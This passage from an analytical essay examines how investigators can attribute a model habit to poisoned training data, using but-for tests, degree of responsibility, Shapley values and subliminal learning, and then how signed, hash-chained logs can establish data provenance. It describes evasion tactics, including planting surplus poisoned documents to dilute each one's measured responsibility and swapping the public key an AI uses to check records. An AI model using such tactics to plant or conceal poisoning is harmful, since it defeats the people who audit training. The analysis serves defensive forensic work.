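The simplest test is to remove one training example, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour is still there. Influence functions, a statistical technique, estimate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight without retraining. Both are versions of the but-for test, so both can miss redundant causes. Suppose an adversary slips 500 documents into the training data, and any 100 of them would be enough to give the model a certain habit. Removing any one document leaves 499, so the habit remains.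 By this test, no document mattered, although the adversary caused the habit.

Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, any 401 of the documents together are a cause, because removing them leaves 99, which is too few. Each document is therefore part of a cause, and the *degree of responsibility*, which Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced, measures how large a part. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues illustrate it with elections. In a vote won 6 to 5, each of the winner's supporters has responsibility 1. In a vote won 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. For one of the adversary's documents, k is 400 and the responsibility is 1/401.

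An adversary could exploit this by planting more documents than necessary. With 5,000 of them, each one's responsibility falls to 1/4,901, which could easily be too low for an investigator to look into. An investigator can instead test contributors by removing everything that came from one source. That works here, but it fails if the developers' own data would have produced the same habit, because removing either source alone would leave the habit in place and the investigator would clear both.

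The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, deals with redundancy differently. For each order in which the documents could be added, it gives all the credit to the one that changes the outcome, and then it averages over all the orders. Each of the 500 documents gets 1/500, so the adversary's total share is 1 however many it planted. But if the developers' data include 100 documents with the same effect, the adversary's share is 5/6, and planting more would raise it. Even estimating shares this way for a real model would take a great many training runs.

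Training can also resemble late preemption. Once a model predicts a certain kind of text well, further examples change it very little. The developers' early examples may therefore have produced a habit that the adversary's later examples would otherwise have produced. To determine which examples produced the habit, an investigator needs saved copies of the model from different stages of training as well as a list of the data.

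Reading the data may not reveal the source either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on these numbers, and it also became fond of owls, although the data contained no reference to them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point. The useful variable for an investigator is which model wrote the numbers, and that information isn't in the data.

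### What signed records can establish

All of these methods depend on records of what happened, which an adversary may be able to change. Digital signatures offer some protection. A signer uses a secret key to produce a short code for a particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but that person may not be the key's rightful owner, and the file's contents may be false.

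A signature's strength as evidence therefore depends on how likely the adversary is to have the key. Suppose the AI starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the developers installed its goal, then finds a signed log saying so. If the developers would certainly have left such a log, and an adversary who installed the goal would have had a 1 percent chance of stealing the key and forging the log, the signature multiplies the odds by 100, to 900 to 1. As with a simulator's forged logs, more entries signed with the same key add almost nothing. A signature from a second key helps a great deal if stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal the other, but very little if both are on the same server.

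Signatures alone also don't reveal deletions. Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code that changes if that entry changes. Altering or deleting an old entry then breaks the chain. An adversary with the key could still rebuild the whole chain, so the server should regularly send its latest fingerprint to people outside the adversary's reach. They can then detect changes made to earlier entries after the fingerprint left the server. This doesn't help if the adversary controlled the server before then and the server never recorded the event truthfully.

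This is a particular problem for preemption, where the witness is something that did not happen. To trace its goal to the developers in the race between two installers, the AI must know that the adversary's installer never got in. A signed entry can record that the developers' installer arrived, but the lack of an entry for the adversary's is evidence only if the server records every arrival. To confirm that it does, the AI would need to know which program the server was running and that nobody could bypass it. A signed fingerprint helps identify the program, if the hardware reports the fingerprint accurately.

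Signed records can establish which files the developers supplied to train a model, who supplied each file and which model generated it. If the training process is exactly repeatable, someone else can rerun it and check whether it produces the same model. A match would show that the listed data were enough to produce the model, but not which of them gave it a particular habit.

Finally, the AI has to check signatures with a public key, and whoever installs the AI can usually choose that key. A preemptor could substitute their own public key and label it as the developers'. The AI would then accept records forged by the preemptor and reject the developers' genuine ones. The developers could discover the switch by comparing the AI's key with their own, but they would have to do so on a machine that the preemptor doesn't control.
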